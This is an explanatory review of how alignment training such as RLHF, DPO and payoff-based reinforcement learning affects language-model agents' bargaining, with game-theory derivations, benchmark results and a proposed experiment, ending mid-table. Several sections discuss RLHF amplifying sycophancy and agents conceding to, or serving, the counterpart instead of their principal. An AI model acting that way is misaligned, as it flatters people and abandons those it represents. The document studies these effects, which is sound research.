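# How RLHF and other alignment methods affect the negotiating performance of language-model agents

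## What negotiation performance and alignment training mean

Large language models write text by predicting it a small piece at a time. Companies turn them into assistants through further training, called alignment, which uses examples and judgements of good conduct to make their answers helpful, honest and agreeable. The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People have begun to use these assistants to bargain over prices and contracts on their behalf, a job in which agreeableness could be a handicap. Whether alignment makes a model a better or worse negotiator depends on what counts as negotiating well and on what the training rewards.

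### A bag of rice

Most of what follows uses an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026). A seller has a kilogram of rice and can sell it on the open market for $1.00. A buyer can get the same amount elsewhere for $2.00. At any price in between, both do better by trading with each other.

A party's outside option, or BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), is what it gets if the talks fail. It determines the party's reservation price, the worst price it would accept. If the seller's reservation price is $1.00 and the buyer's is $2.00, the $1.00 gap is the joint surplus, the total gain that a deal brings both sides over their outside options. If they settle at $1.30, the seller gains 30 cents and the buyer gains 70 cents, so their surplus shares are 0.30 and 0.70. A price of $1.50 splits the surplus evenly, and many studies use that even split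 as their benchmark.

Outside options matter even when nobody walks away. Sebenius, in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, complains that people often treat them as relevant only once talks reach an impasse. Suppose the seller, before any haggling, finds a shopkeeper who will pay $1.40. The joint surplus shrinks to 60 cents and the even split moves up to $1.70, so the seller would gain 20 cents without bargaining any better. Comparing two agents' deals therefore tells you little unless both had the same alternatives, which is why experiments give each side its reservation price at the start.

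Usually neither side knows the other's limit. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School advises negotiators to estimate it and use the estimate to work out the zone of possible agreement, the range of terms that both sides would accept. That zone can be empty. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) drew reservation prices at random, so in roughly 35% of their simulated bargains no price could benefit both parties. The right outcome in those cases is no deal, so an agent that always closes gets them wrong.

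When price is the only issue, every cent one side gains is a cent the other loses. Adding a second issue can leave both sides better off. If the seller can deliver the rice for 10 cents and the buyer would pay 40 cents to avoid the trip, delivery raises the joint surplus from $1.00 to $1.30. At a delivered price of $1.75, each side gains 65 cents, compared with 50 cents from an even split without delivery.

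*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from business-school exercises of both kinds. In one, a recruiter and a candidate settle salary, bonus, start date, location and job assignment, and good negotiators concede on issues that matter little to them but a lot to the other side. In another, an inventor who is optimistic about regulatory approval licenses a product to a firm that doubts it. A bonus payable only on approval is therefore worth more to the inventor than the firm expects to pay. If the firm puts the chance of approval at 10% and the inventor puts it at 50%, a $100 bonus has an expected cost of $10 to the firm and an expected value of $50 to the inventor.

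Haggling over price and trading off several issues seem to be partly separate skills. Zhu and colleagues ranked 13 models by the share they won in each kind of negotiation. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in multi-issue deals but eleventh in price-only haggling. GPT-5 led the price haggling by a clear margin and came fourth in multi-issue deals, though the top models in multi-issue deals were too close to rank with confidence.

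### Several numbers where one would be convenient

If a failed negotiation counts as zero gain, an agent's expected payoff in a price bargain, as a fraction of the joint surplus, is a simple product:

expected payoff = agreement rate × average surplus share when there is a deal

An agent that reaches agreement 95% of the time and wins a share of 0.45 in those deals has an expected payoff of 0.428. A tougher agent that wins 0.55 but reaches agreement only 75% of the time has an expected payoff of 0.413. On the bag of rice, that is about 43 cents against 41. The tougher agent looks better in any table that covers only completed deals, but it is the worse choice unless it can raise its agreement rate above roughly 78%.

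Bergemann and colleagues rank models by this same product. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 took 47.2% of the surplus when it made a deal and closed 98.0% of the bargains in which a good deal existed, for a product of 46.3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took 24.3% and closed 86.4%, for a product of 21.0%. Of the five buyers tested, o3 had the highest figure on both measures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and still had the lowest agreement rate. An accommodating agent that accepts worse prices therefore does not necessarily close more deals.

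A single score also doesn't show which factor changed. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) reports fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on negotiation games it had played against itself. Its scores rose, mostly because it reached agreement more often, not because it bargained harder. Before training, the model broke the format of the game in 14% of the partly competitive games, for instance by sending a message and a formal proposal at once. After training, it did so in fewer than 1%.

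The product counts fractions of a surplus, so a failed deal over rice weighs as much as a failed deal over a house. An agent whose talks break down mainly when a lot is at stake will make less money than one would expect from its score. In deals over several issues, the result also depends on a third factor, the size of the total that the two sides create.

Agents can also make the mistake of accepting a deal that is worse than no deal. A seller who accepts 90 cents for rice that would fetch a dollar on the open market raises the agreement rate but loses 10 cents. Economists say that an agent that never accepts such a deal satisfies individual rationality. Bergemann and colleagues found few violations when a good deal was available, with every model accepting a loss in under 1% of those bargains. When no good deal existed, pressure from a strong counterpart made losses more common. GPT-4.1,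 selling to o3, agreed to a losing price in 11.5% of such bargains. A score computed only on bargains with something to gain excludes these losses, so evaluations also need to report the rate of bad acceptances separately. None of these figures measures whether the agent was truthful while negotiating.

### Who sits on the other side

The easiest way to test a negotiating model is self-play, in which it bargains with a copy of itself. This limits what the test can show about alignment, because the buyer's and seller's shares of every deal add up to one and the same model holds both. Its share of completed deals, averaged over the two roles, is therefore one half, however tough or soft it is. If failed talks count as zero, the average is half the agreement rate.

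Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in self-play. When both copies knew each other's reservation price, the buyer took 0.519 of the surplus and the seller 0.481. When only the seller knew both prices, the buyer took 0.701 and the seller 0.287. This large change in the split gives some evidence of how the model handles private information, but the sum of the second pair, 0.988, is just the agreement rate.

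Bergemann and colleagues ran self-play and cross-play (a model against different models) in one tournament, so comparing the two can show what self-play tests miss. The figures are average shares of the surplus in completed deals. Those in the lower half are averaged over all five models as opponents, including the model itself.

| | o3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Against itself, as buyer | 32.3% | 48.5% |
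| Against itself, as seller | 67.7% | 51.5% |
| Average of the two roles | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Against all five, as buyer | 47.2% | 35.1% |
| Against all five, as seller | 77.0% | 49.6% |
| Average of the two roles | 62.1% | 42.4% |

The two models both average one half in self-play, but their scores differ by nearly 20 percentage points against the same set of opponents. A training method that made a tough negotiator give in easily would not change its self-play average, because both copies would become equally weak.

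Self-play can still reveal errors and failures to agree, and in deals over several issues it shows how much of the possible surplus two copies of a model obtain. Zhu and colleagues report that in a job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of business students reached on average 87.4% of the largest possible total, while pairs of GPT-5 reached 96.0% and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.4%. However, even agreement rates may not carry over to other partners. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), an early comparison of self-play with negotiation between different models, found that Claude 2 excelled at reaching agreement with itself but ranked lower when it negotiated with other models.

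Cross-play measures toughness only relative to the opponents in the pool, and the roles are rarely equal. In the tournament above, the seller always named a price first, and sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing. Zhu and colleagues therefore had every model meet every other in both roles, balanced who spoke first, and fitted a statistical model that separates skill from the advantages of role and speaking order. In their price-haggling exercise, having the favoured role mattered about as much as the skill gap between GPT-5, which ranked first, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked sixth. When a model is tested in only one role, it is easy to mistake the role's effect for the model's skill.

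### From base model to assistant

Alignment training starts from a base model, which has been pretrained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares a base model's output with that of a model trained further. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3, which was made by training Llama 3.1 further, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. A base model given the start of a negotiation might well write the counterpart's lines too, since it has only learned to continue text.

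The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good answers to example requests, token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the standard recipe in 2022, was trained on about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3 on about a million. The behavior the model learns depends on the examples. Demonstrations from a patient assistant teach it patience, and Bergemann and colleagues used the same technique to teach small models to hold out for better terms.

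RLHF trains an assistant on comparisons instead of demonstrations. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert stresses that RLHF works on whole responses and teaches which of two is better, including what to avoid, whereas supervised fine-tuning only shows what to copy.

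Standard RLHF scores a single reply to a fixed prompt, and the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Multi-turn versions exist, but in the usual form, a gracious concession in the third message of a negotiation can earn a high score for its tone. That score isn't reduced if the concession leads to a poor price in the eighth message.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. DPO is much simpler to run, and many openly published models use it.

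The comparisons can also come from a model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles. A model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revised versions. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a principle from the list, and these judgements replace human ones in RLHF. According to Lambert, a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but have biases that the trained model picks up. If the judging model favoured conciliatory replies, the assistant would probably learn to produce them.

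All these methods train a model toward somebody's idea of a good answer, whereas payoff training rewards it for the deal it reaches. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer whose reward was its share of the joint surplus. In the rice example, a purchase at $1.30 would earn a reward of 0.70. A purchase at $2.00 would earn nothing, the same as no deal, and an offer above the buyer's limit would end the episode with a reward of minus 1. No person or model judges whether the buyer was pleasant. Before this training, the original chat model tended to open very close to the most it was allowed to pay, roughly as if our buyer had begun at $1.95.

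Liu and colleagues call that starting point their "base model", although it was an instruction-tuned chat model. The "base agents" of Zhu and colleagues are also finished chat models, working without extra planning tools. Neither is a base model in Lambert's sense. A comparison that starts from a chat model measures the effect of adding something to an aligned model, but not the effect of the earlier alignment.

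RLHF is now only one of many training stages in commercial models, which makes it even harder to tell why a chat model concedes too readily. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, alternates fine-tuning with large-scale reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers, and uses preference rewards only in its last stage. Some newer recipes train several specialist models and then distil them into one. The leading American companies do not publish their recipes in full. Researchers disagree about which stage is to blame. Bergemann and colleagues attribute such failures to pretraining, which they say rewards "fluency and agreeableness". Liu and colleagues blame alignment techniques, which they think produce fluent conversation without strategic judgement. Lambert's description of pretraining fits the second view better, since predicting text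 rewards only accuracy and the web contains plenty of text from hard bargainers. But both papers infer the cause from the behaviour of finished chat models, which differ from their base models by all the later training stages combined.

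## Why alignment might help or hurt bargaining, and how to test it

Testing a finished chat model can't show which of its many training stages made it concede. But the effect of preference training on a bargainer can be derived from a short formula. According to the formula, preference training makes a model concede more if the judges of its answers like concessions and less if they like firmness. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether alignment helps or hurts, but it can show how large the effect might be and what an experiment would have to measure.

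### The formula behind RLHF

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to every possible reply y to a prompt x. Lambert writes the goal of RLHF as finding the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score that the reward model gives to the policy's replies. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref, and is zero if nothing has changed. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from π_ref to get a higher score.

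The best policy has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Lambert proves that the resulting distribution is optimal by rearranging the objective until the only part that depends on π is its KL divergence from that distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best π is that distribution. DPO aims at the same optimum.

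Suppose a buyer offers $1.20 for a kilogram of rice that the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00. The starting model would accept with probability 0.30 and otherwise make a counteroffer. Raters mildly prefer accepting, and the reward model scores it 0.5 higher than countering. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual link between scores and choices, this gap means that raters pick the accepting reply 62% of the time. With β = 0.5, accepting gets a weight of 0.30 × e¹ = 0.815 and countering keeps a weight of 0.70, so the trained model accepts with probability 0.815/1.515, or about 0.54. With β = 0.1, the weight for accepting is 0.30 × e⁵ = 44.5, and the probability of acceptance rises to about 0.98.

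| Probability of accepting after training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters favour accepting by 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Raters are indifferent | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Raters favour countering by 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.003 |

These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why β matters as much as the raters' preferences. Accepting every time would earn the full reward of 0.5, but at β = 0.5 the penalty for moving that far would be 0.60, so the optimal acceptance rate is only 0.54. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the same change would be only 0.12.

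A negotiation also gives the model several chances to give in. If the buyer makes three offers like this one, the starting model turns them all down 34% of the time. At an acceptance rate of 0.54, that falls to 10%.

### When raters reward agreement

The direction of the effect depends on what raters like, and the best evidence on that concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the person it is talking to. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more likely to endorse a false belief that the user has expressed. Their exact condition is a covariance. Agreement becomes more common if, among the starting model's own replies, agreeing goes together with a high value of exp(reward/β). When optimisation is weak, this reduces to comparing two averages: agreement increases if the reward model scores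 agreeing replies higher, on average, than correcting ones. (They define β the other way up, so in their paper a larger β means stronger optimisation.)

The gap in scores depends on the average log-odds of raters' preferences, which gives strong preferences extra weight, so a majority in favour of agreement isn't enough to produce it. For example, nine in ten accepting replies might be courteous deals, which raters prefer to a refusal 60% of the time, and the tenth a ruinous sale, which they reject 99% of the time. Raters would then choose the accepting reply in 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds would be about −0.09, so light training on these preferences would make the model slightly less likely to accept, because the strong dislike of ruinous sales outweighs the mild preference for courteous deals.

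Shapira and colleagues compared how public reward models score replies that agree with a user's mistake and replies that correct it. They added a mistaken belief, such as a tentative wrong answer, to factual questions, then generated and scored 64 replies of each kind per prompt. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. A model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model it started from.

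These results support the mechanism, but they also show that the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The effect on bargaining depends on whether negotiation messages resemble those prompts or the ones where the reward favoured agreement. There is reason to suspect the latter, because a rater who doesn't know the reservation price can judge a message's tone but not whether its price is good, and loses nothing from a bad deal.

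In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) suggest that training for agreeableness gives an agent an incentive to concede too early or to accept the counterpart's framing. They offer this as a possible explanation for concessions that might also result from weak reasoning. Their experiments could not separate the two explanations because they did not vary alignment. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small models that, before payoff training, often treated reaching agreement as valuable in itself. A reward for agreement would produce that behaviour, but so would imitation of polite text or a failure to work out what the principal wanted.

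Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops the amplification, a penalty on agreement just large enough to cancel its advantage. In the rice example the penalty would be 0.5, and acceptance would stay at 0.30 whatever the value of β. The penalty would be harder to use in negotiation than on factual questions. Penalising every acceptance would produce an agent that never closes a deal, so the developer would need a way to recognise which agreements are bad.

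### What softness costs in theory

If training does leave a model too eager to settle, two classic models of bargaining put a price on it. In the first, the parties take turns proposing how to split a fixed sum, and delay makes the sum worth less to them. A discount factor δ measures patience: with δ = 0.95, a dollar one round from now is worth 95 cents today. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, proved that rational players have only one outcome open to them if neither believes empty threats. The side that makes the first offer gets

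(1 − δ₁δ₂)⁻¹ × (1 − δ₂)

where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ the other side's.

To derive this, let x be the first mover's share when it proposes, and y its share when the other side proposes. Each proposer offers only enough for the other to accept. The other side therefore offers y = δ₁x, the value to the first mover of refusing and proposing x a round later. Similarly, the first mover leaves the other side 1 − x = δ₂(1 − y). Substituting the first equation into the second gives the formula.

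If both discount factors are 0.95, the first mover gets about 0.51 of the surplus. A seller who makes the first offer for the rice would gain 51 cents and sell at $1.51. If the seller's factor falls to 0.8 while the buyer's stays at 0.95, the seller's share drops to about 0.21 and the price to $1.21. The seller still moves first but gets less because the buyer knows the seller is less patient.

Delay matters little to a computer program, so for language models the discount factor is better interpreted in terms of the risk that talks break down than in terms of impatience. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain that players who are indifferent to time behave in essentially the same way as impatient ones if each refusal might end the talks. The discount factor is then one minus the probability of a breakdown. A model that acts as though each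 refusal had a 20% chance of ending the talks, when the true chance is 5%, would bargain much like the impatient seller.

How much a player loses by being softer depends on how softness enters the model. If each round costs the players a fixed amount instead of a fraction, Rubinstein's result becomes close to winner-take-all. A seller who makes the first offer and loses 2 cents per round, facing a buyer who loses 1 cent, ends up with 1 cent of the dollar. People don't bargain so mechanically. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness, as well as rationality, shaped the results, with some players inclined to refuse unequal offers. The fall from 0.51 to 0.21 is best read as showing the direction of the effect, not its size, since nobody knows what discount factor, if any, describes a given language model.

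Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked which split rational parties would accept as a fair bargain, without modelling the sequence of offers. He required that the split waste no possible gain, treat the parties alike when their positions are alike, and stay the same if options they would not have chosen are removed. It also can't depend on the scale used to measure each party's utility, because that scale is arbitrary. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the split that maximises the product of the two parties' utility gains.

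In Nash's framework, softness can take the form of risk aversion. Suppose that the agent's utility from a share x is xᵃ, with a below 1, and that the counterpart's utility is simply its own share, 1 − x. With a = 0.5, the agent values a certain 25 cents as highly as an even chance of a dollar. The product xᵃ(1 − x) is largest where a(1 − x) = x, which gives

x = a / (1 + a)

An agent with a = 1 gets half. With a = 0.5 it gets one third, so the seller would settle for $1.33 instead of $1.50. Experiments on the same model before and after training could test whether alignment makes models more risk-averse.

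Both theories leave out bargaining skill. Nash assumes that the parties are equally skilled, and Binmore and colleagues set aside how someone could become a better bargainer. Their formulas can estimate the effect of a change in an agent's preferences, but not what happens if alignment makes a model worse at reading its opponent or better at remembering its instructions.

### Commitment cuts both ways

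A soft agent also has trouble making credible threats. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that bargaining strength often comes from being unable to concede. His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so he won't pay it. A seller who can see the bet and can't undo it does best to accept $16,000.

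An agreeable model looks like the opposite of this buyer. If a counterpart has learned that a model usually softens after two refusals, it can ignore the model's "final offer". Binmore and colleagues point out more generally that an opponent can dismiss a threat unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. Because many people may use copies of one model, counterparts could learn its weaknesses much faster than a human negotiator's.

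But another of Schelling's examples supports the opposite conclusion. A buyer can send an agent who is authorized to pay at most $16,000, at a time when the board that set the limit cannot meet to change it. If the seller knows this, the buyer wins the negotiation because the agent cannot offer more. An aligned model that reliably follows its principal's instructions could be this kind of agent.

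In the rice example, the seller could instruct its agent never to go below $1.70, even though any price above $1.00 would be a gain. A buyer who believes the limit is real does better to pay $1.70 than to spend $2.00 elsewhere, and the seller keeps 70 cents of the surplus. Here obedience makes the agent tougher than the seller would be in person. A model that followed instructions but also gave in to persuasion would lose this advantage.

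The tactic risks the kind of stalemate Schelling warned about. If the buyer has also sent an obedient agent, with a limit of $1.30, the talks fail and a dollar of surplus is lost. Commitments can also shift the advantage to the other side. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players visibly commit to a share before each round. When commitments are nearly free and the talks can last very long, the second mover gets the advantage that the first mover has in Rubinstein's model. With discount factors of 0.95, the first mover's share would fall from 0.51 to 0.49.

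### How alignment could help

Honesty training might make a model's stated price limit more believable. Schelling observed that it is easier to convince someone of a truth than of a falsehood, because the truth comes with evidence such as audited accounts. A model's record of accurate statements could provide similar evidence. If the model told a buyer that its instructions forbade a price below $1.70, the buyer would have reason to believe it, but not if the model were known to bluff. This helps only if the counterpart can identify the model and has grounds to trust it. Otherwise, the honest agent gives up bluffing without becoming more credible.

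An agent that checks every offer against its private reservation price won't accept a loss, however friendly or insistent the counterpart is. Base models are poorly suited to this kind of checking, so fine-tuning on demonstrations could improve bargaining simply by making the model act as one party throughout the negotiation.

Fewer failed talks can also make up for softer terms, as they did for the agent that won a share of only 0.45 but reached agreement 95% of the time. But a softer agent may not close more deals. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the model that conceded fastest also had the lowest agreement rate.

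Even risk aversion can be an advantage. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that it need not hurt a party under Nash's rule when a deal might leave someone worse off than no deal. A seller asked to deliver rice on credit could lose both the rice and the money, so the more the seller fears that outcome, the better the terms the buyer must offer to get an agreement. Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, studied parties who don't know each other's preferences and each wait for the other to give in. There, greater risk aversion on one side could leave the opponent worse off, and a party might even want to appear more risk-averse than it was. The one-third share in Nash's model therefore applies only to safe deals between parties who know each other's preferences.

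Training preferences could also favour firmness. A developer could tell raters what each principal wants and ask which message serves that person better. By the RLHF formula, the same algorithm that raised an acceptance rate from 0.30 to 0.98 would then lower it from 0.30 to 0.003.

### Helpful to whom?

Much of the disagreement arises because "helpful" can mean pleasing the person the agent is talking to or helping the person it represents. In ordinary use, an assistant talks to the person it serves, so doing one usually does the other. In a negotiation, the two conflict because the seller's agent mostly talks to the buyer, who wants a lower price and may ask for it politely.

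Developers generally intend helpfulness to mean service to the principal. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, sets the aim of helping the people Claude works with "or on behalf of", as well as society. It distinguishes these principals from third parties, whose interests should carry some weight but whose instructions don't have the same standing. An agent built to this specification and negotiating for a seller would be courteous to the buyer without sacrificing the seller's interests.

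Chat models read conversations through a template that marks text as developer instructions, user messages or the model's own replies. If a negotiation program marks the counterpart's messages as user messages, a model trained to satisfy the user could end up trying to satisfy the counterpart. Albayaydh and Zhao describe sycophancy as deference to "a user's or counterpart's" views, but Shapira and colleagues studied only deference to the user's. An experiment could test whether the tendency carries over to a counterpart by changing how the counterpart's messages are marked while keeping every word of the conversation the same.

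### One starting point, several kinds of training

A clean test would train four copies of the same pretrained model. All four would first learn from the same demonstrations of ordinary assistant work, with no bargaining in them. The first copy would get no further training. The second would then get preference training on helpfulness alone, and the third would get preference training on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The fourth would get no preference training and would instead be rewarded for the value of its deals. Comparing each of the last three with the first would isolate the effect of the extra training.

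Openly published models come close to this design. Tülu 3 was trained on demonstrations, then on preferences, then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Comparing its successive stages would show the effect of adding each one to the previous stages, but not whether reinforcement learning would have worked differently without the preference stage.

The payoff arm shows how well the same starting model could bargain if it were trained directly on the payoff from its deals. This training doesn't necessarily produce the toughest agent. In their pilot training runs, Bergemann and colleagues found that demonstrations taught the model to be selective, but the reinforcement learning that followed biased it toward closing deals. They also trained against only one opponent, GPT-4.1. A payoff arm should practise against opponents that don't appear in the final test, because otherwise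 it may just learn the test opponents' habits.

All arms then negotiate against the same fixed panel of opponents, because self-play would hide a general loss of toughness. The panel should include stubborn and conciliatory opponents, and at least one simple program with a known rule for making concessions. Every arm plays both buyer and seller, speaks first half the time, and sometimes faces a case with no profitable deal. As in Bergemann and colleagues' evaluation, the scores should cover whether the agent avoids losses, how well it bargains for its side, and whether trades happen when they should.

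### Differences that could pass for bargaining ability

Output format is the easiest confound to overlook. A negotiation program has to recognise offers and acceptances in the model's text, and it counts any agreement it misses as a failure. Albayaydh and Zhao found such errors in their own experiment. After they corrected them, the two models' success rates in free conversation were about 97% and 93.3%, a much smaller gap than their first analysis had suggested. Each model had 30 trials, so the remaining gap is a single negotiation. Giving every arm of an experiment the same simple form for binding offers would reduce the problem, but researchers should still check a sample of the failed talks for missed agreements.

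The chat template causes a similar problem. A base model has had little or no training on the template's markers, so it may perform badly in a format that its aligned versions handle easily. A fairer test gives the base model a plain transcript with a few example exchanges and forces it to stop at the end of its turn. The aligned models should then do some negotiations in plain transcripts too, so that an effect of format isn't mistaken for an effect of training.

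The prompt can affect bargaining as much as the training does. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or refuse. Albayaydh and Zhao note that several studies of this game found that language models reject low offers unless told to act as purely rational maximisers. An aligned model might bargain softly because its prompt left the goal unclear. Each arm should therefore be tested with both a neutral prompt and one that tells the model to get as much as possible for its principal. If the second prompt removes the gap between arms, alignment has changed a default that users can override.

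Capability is harder to hold constant. Lambert notes that preference training usually improves capabilities slightly as well as changing style, so an aligned arm might get better deals because it does arithmetic more reliably. Short quizzes can check whether each arm can state its reservation price and calculate the value of an offer. A stronger control is an extra arm that gets a comparable amount of reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, with no training in agreeableness.

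The strength of optimisation also matters. In the worked case, identical preferences gave acceptance rates of 0.54 and 0.98 depending on that strength, so a single helpfulness arm at one value of β could miss the effect or exaggerate it. Several arms at different values would show whether bargaining changes steadily as optimisation gets stronger. It might not, because Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimisation a few agreeing replies with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change.

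### How many negotiations the test needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 0.03 in surplus share, or 3 cents on the bag of rice, and that the share varies between negotiations with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent negotiations in each arm is

n = 2 × (0.2 / 0.03)² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 700

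The two numbers in the last bracket come from the false-alarm threshold and the chance of detection. With only 30 negotiations per arm, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 0.14. An experiment this small could therefore miss a loss several times larger than 3 cents.

The figure of 700 covers only completed deals. If failed talks count as zero, outcomes vary more and the required number rises, to about 945 with an agreement rate of 90% and an average share of 0.45. Differences in the agreement rate itself are even harder to detect, and telling 90% from 93% takes roughly 1,350 negotiations per arm. Using the same reservation prices and opponents for every arm reduces the number needed, because researchers can then compare results case by case. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, about 350 completed negotiations per arm would be enough to detect the original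 difference in share.

Repeating a few scenarios, such as bargaining over one bag of rice, provides less information than running the same number of different bargains. More conversations also can't make up for having only one training run. Two runs with the same data can produce somewhat different models, and 700 negotiations with a single checkpoint measure only that checkpoint, though very precisely. To support a claim about a training method, researchers would need to repeat the training several times.

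A factorial design, which tries every combination of conditions, can test several effects with one set of negotiations. Four training arms, two prompts and two slots for the counterpart's messages make 16 combinations. Spreading the 700 negotiations in each arm evenly over its four combinations doesn't weaken the overall comparison between arms. Testing whether the slot changes the gap between two arms by 0.03 takes four times as many negotiations, about 2,800 per arm.

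### What each result would support

The competing explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Preference training makes the model soft | The helpfulness arm wins a smaller share than the demonstrations arm, and the gap grows as β falls |
| The model tries to help the wrong party | The gap shrinks when the counterpart's messages arrive as quoted text outside the user's slot |
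| Discipline outweighs softness | The helpfulness arm has fewer losing deals and breakdowns, and a higher expected payoff |
| Honesty makes limits credible | The arm trained for honesty does better than the helpfulness arm, mainly against opponents who know about its training |
| General capability explains the change | The arm trained on mathematics changes as much as the helpfulness arm |

Several of these could be true at once. A helpfulness arm might accept worse prices and still earn more because fewer of its negotiations fail. If the demonstrations arm were already softer than the base model, the demonstrations would explain at least part of the softness that papers now attribute to RLHF. If none of the preference arms differed from the demonstrations arm, the strength of that evidence would depend on the size of the experiment. With 700 independent deals per arm, an observed difference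 of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.02, which would rule out a loss of 0.03 for those checkpoints.

The payoff arm gives the most direct evidence on whether alignment and strategic skill trade off. If it far outperformed the helpfulness arm, that would show that helpfulness training had left room for better bargaining, but not that it had prevented the model from learning to bargain better. To test that, researchers could give the helpfulness arm the same payoff training. If it caught up while remaining as honest and helpful in other tasks as before, the trade-off would come from what developers had chosen to reward. If it gained bargaining skill only by becoming less honest or helpful, that choice would not fully explain the trade-off.

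## The same models before and after alignment training

No study appears to have compared the deals that a base model and its aligned version win against the same opponents. But researchers have compared such pairs on how well they predict people's decisions, how much risk they take and how easily they give way to other speakers, all of which matter in bargaining. Some of the results fit poorly with the idea that alignment makes models timid and deferential.

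### Predicting 10,050 human decisions

The largest comparison uses 120 pairs of openly published models, each pair a base model and an aligned version from the same organisation. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests how well each model predicts what people did in strategic games. (Eilam Shapira, the first author, is not the Itai Shapira who studied RLHF and sycophancy.) The paper counts a model as aligned if it has had any training beyond next-token prediction, typically supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF or DPO, so the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the other training.

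Most of the decisions come from *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark in which people played against language models without being told that their opponents were models. In the bargaining game, players take turns making offers, as in Rubinstein's model. In the price negotiation, the responder can accept, refuse, or trade with an outsider for zero surplus. In the persuasion game, a seller describes products over 20 rounds, and a buyer decides each time whether to buy. The remaining decisions come from ten-round matrix games, in which both players choose between two actions and a table gives the payoffs. One of these is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

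For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules, the person's role and the conversation so far, followed by the start of a line of code that the decision would complete. Instead of having the model write a message, they read off the probability it assigned to each permitted next word. If "accept" had a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, the predicted chance of acceptance was 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 0.60. The score was the correlation between these predictions and the real decisions, with acceptance counted as 1 and rejection as 0.

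| Game | Human decisions | Base model predicts better | Aligned model predicts better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Price negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| All | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

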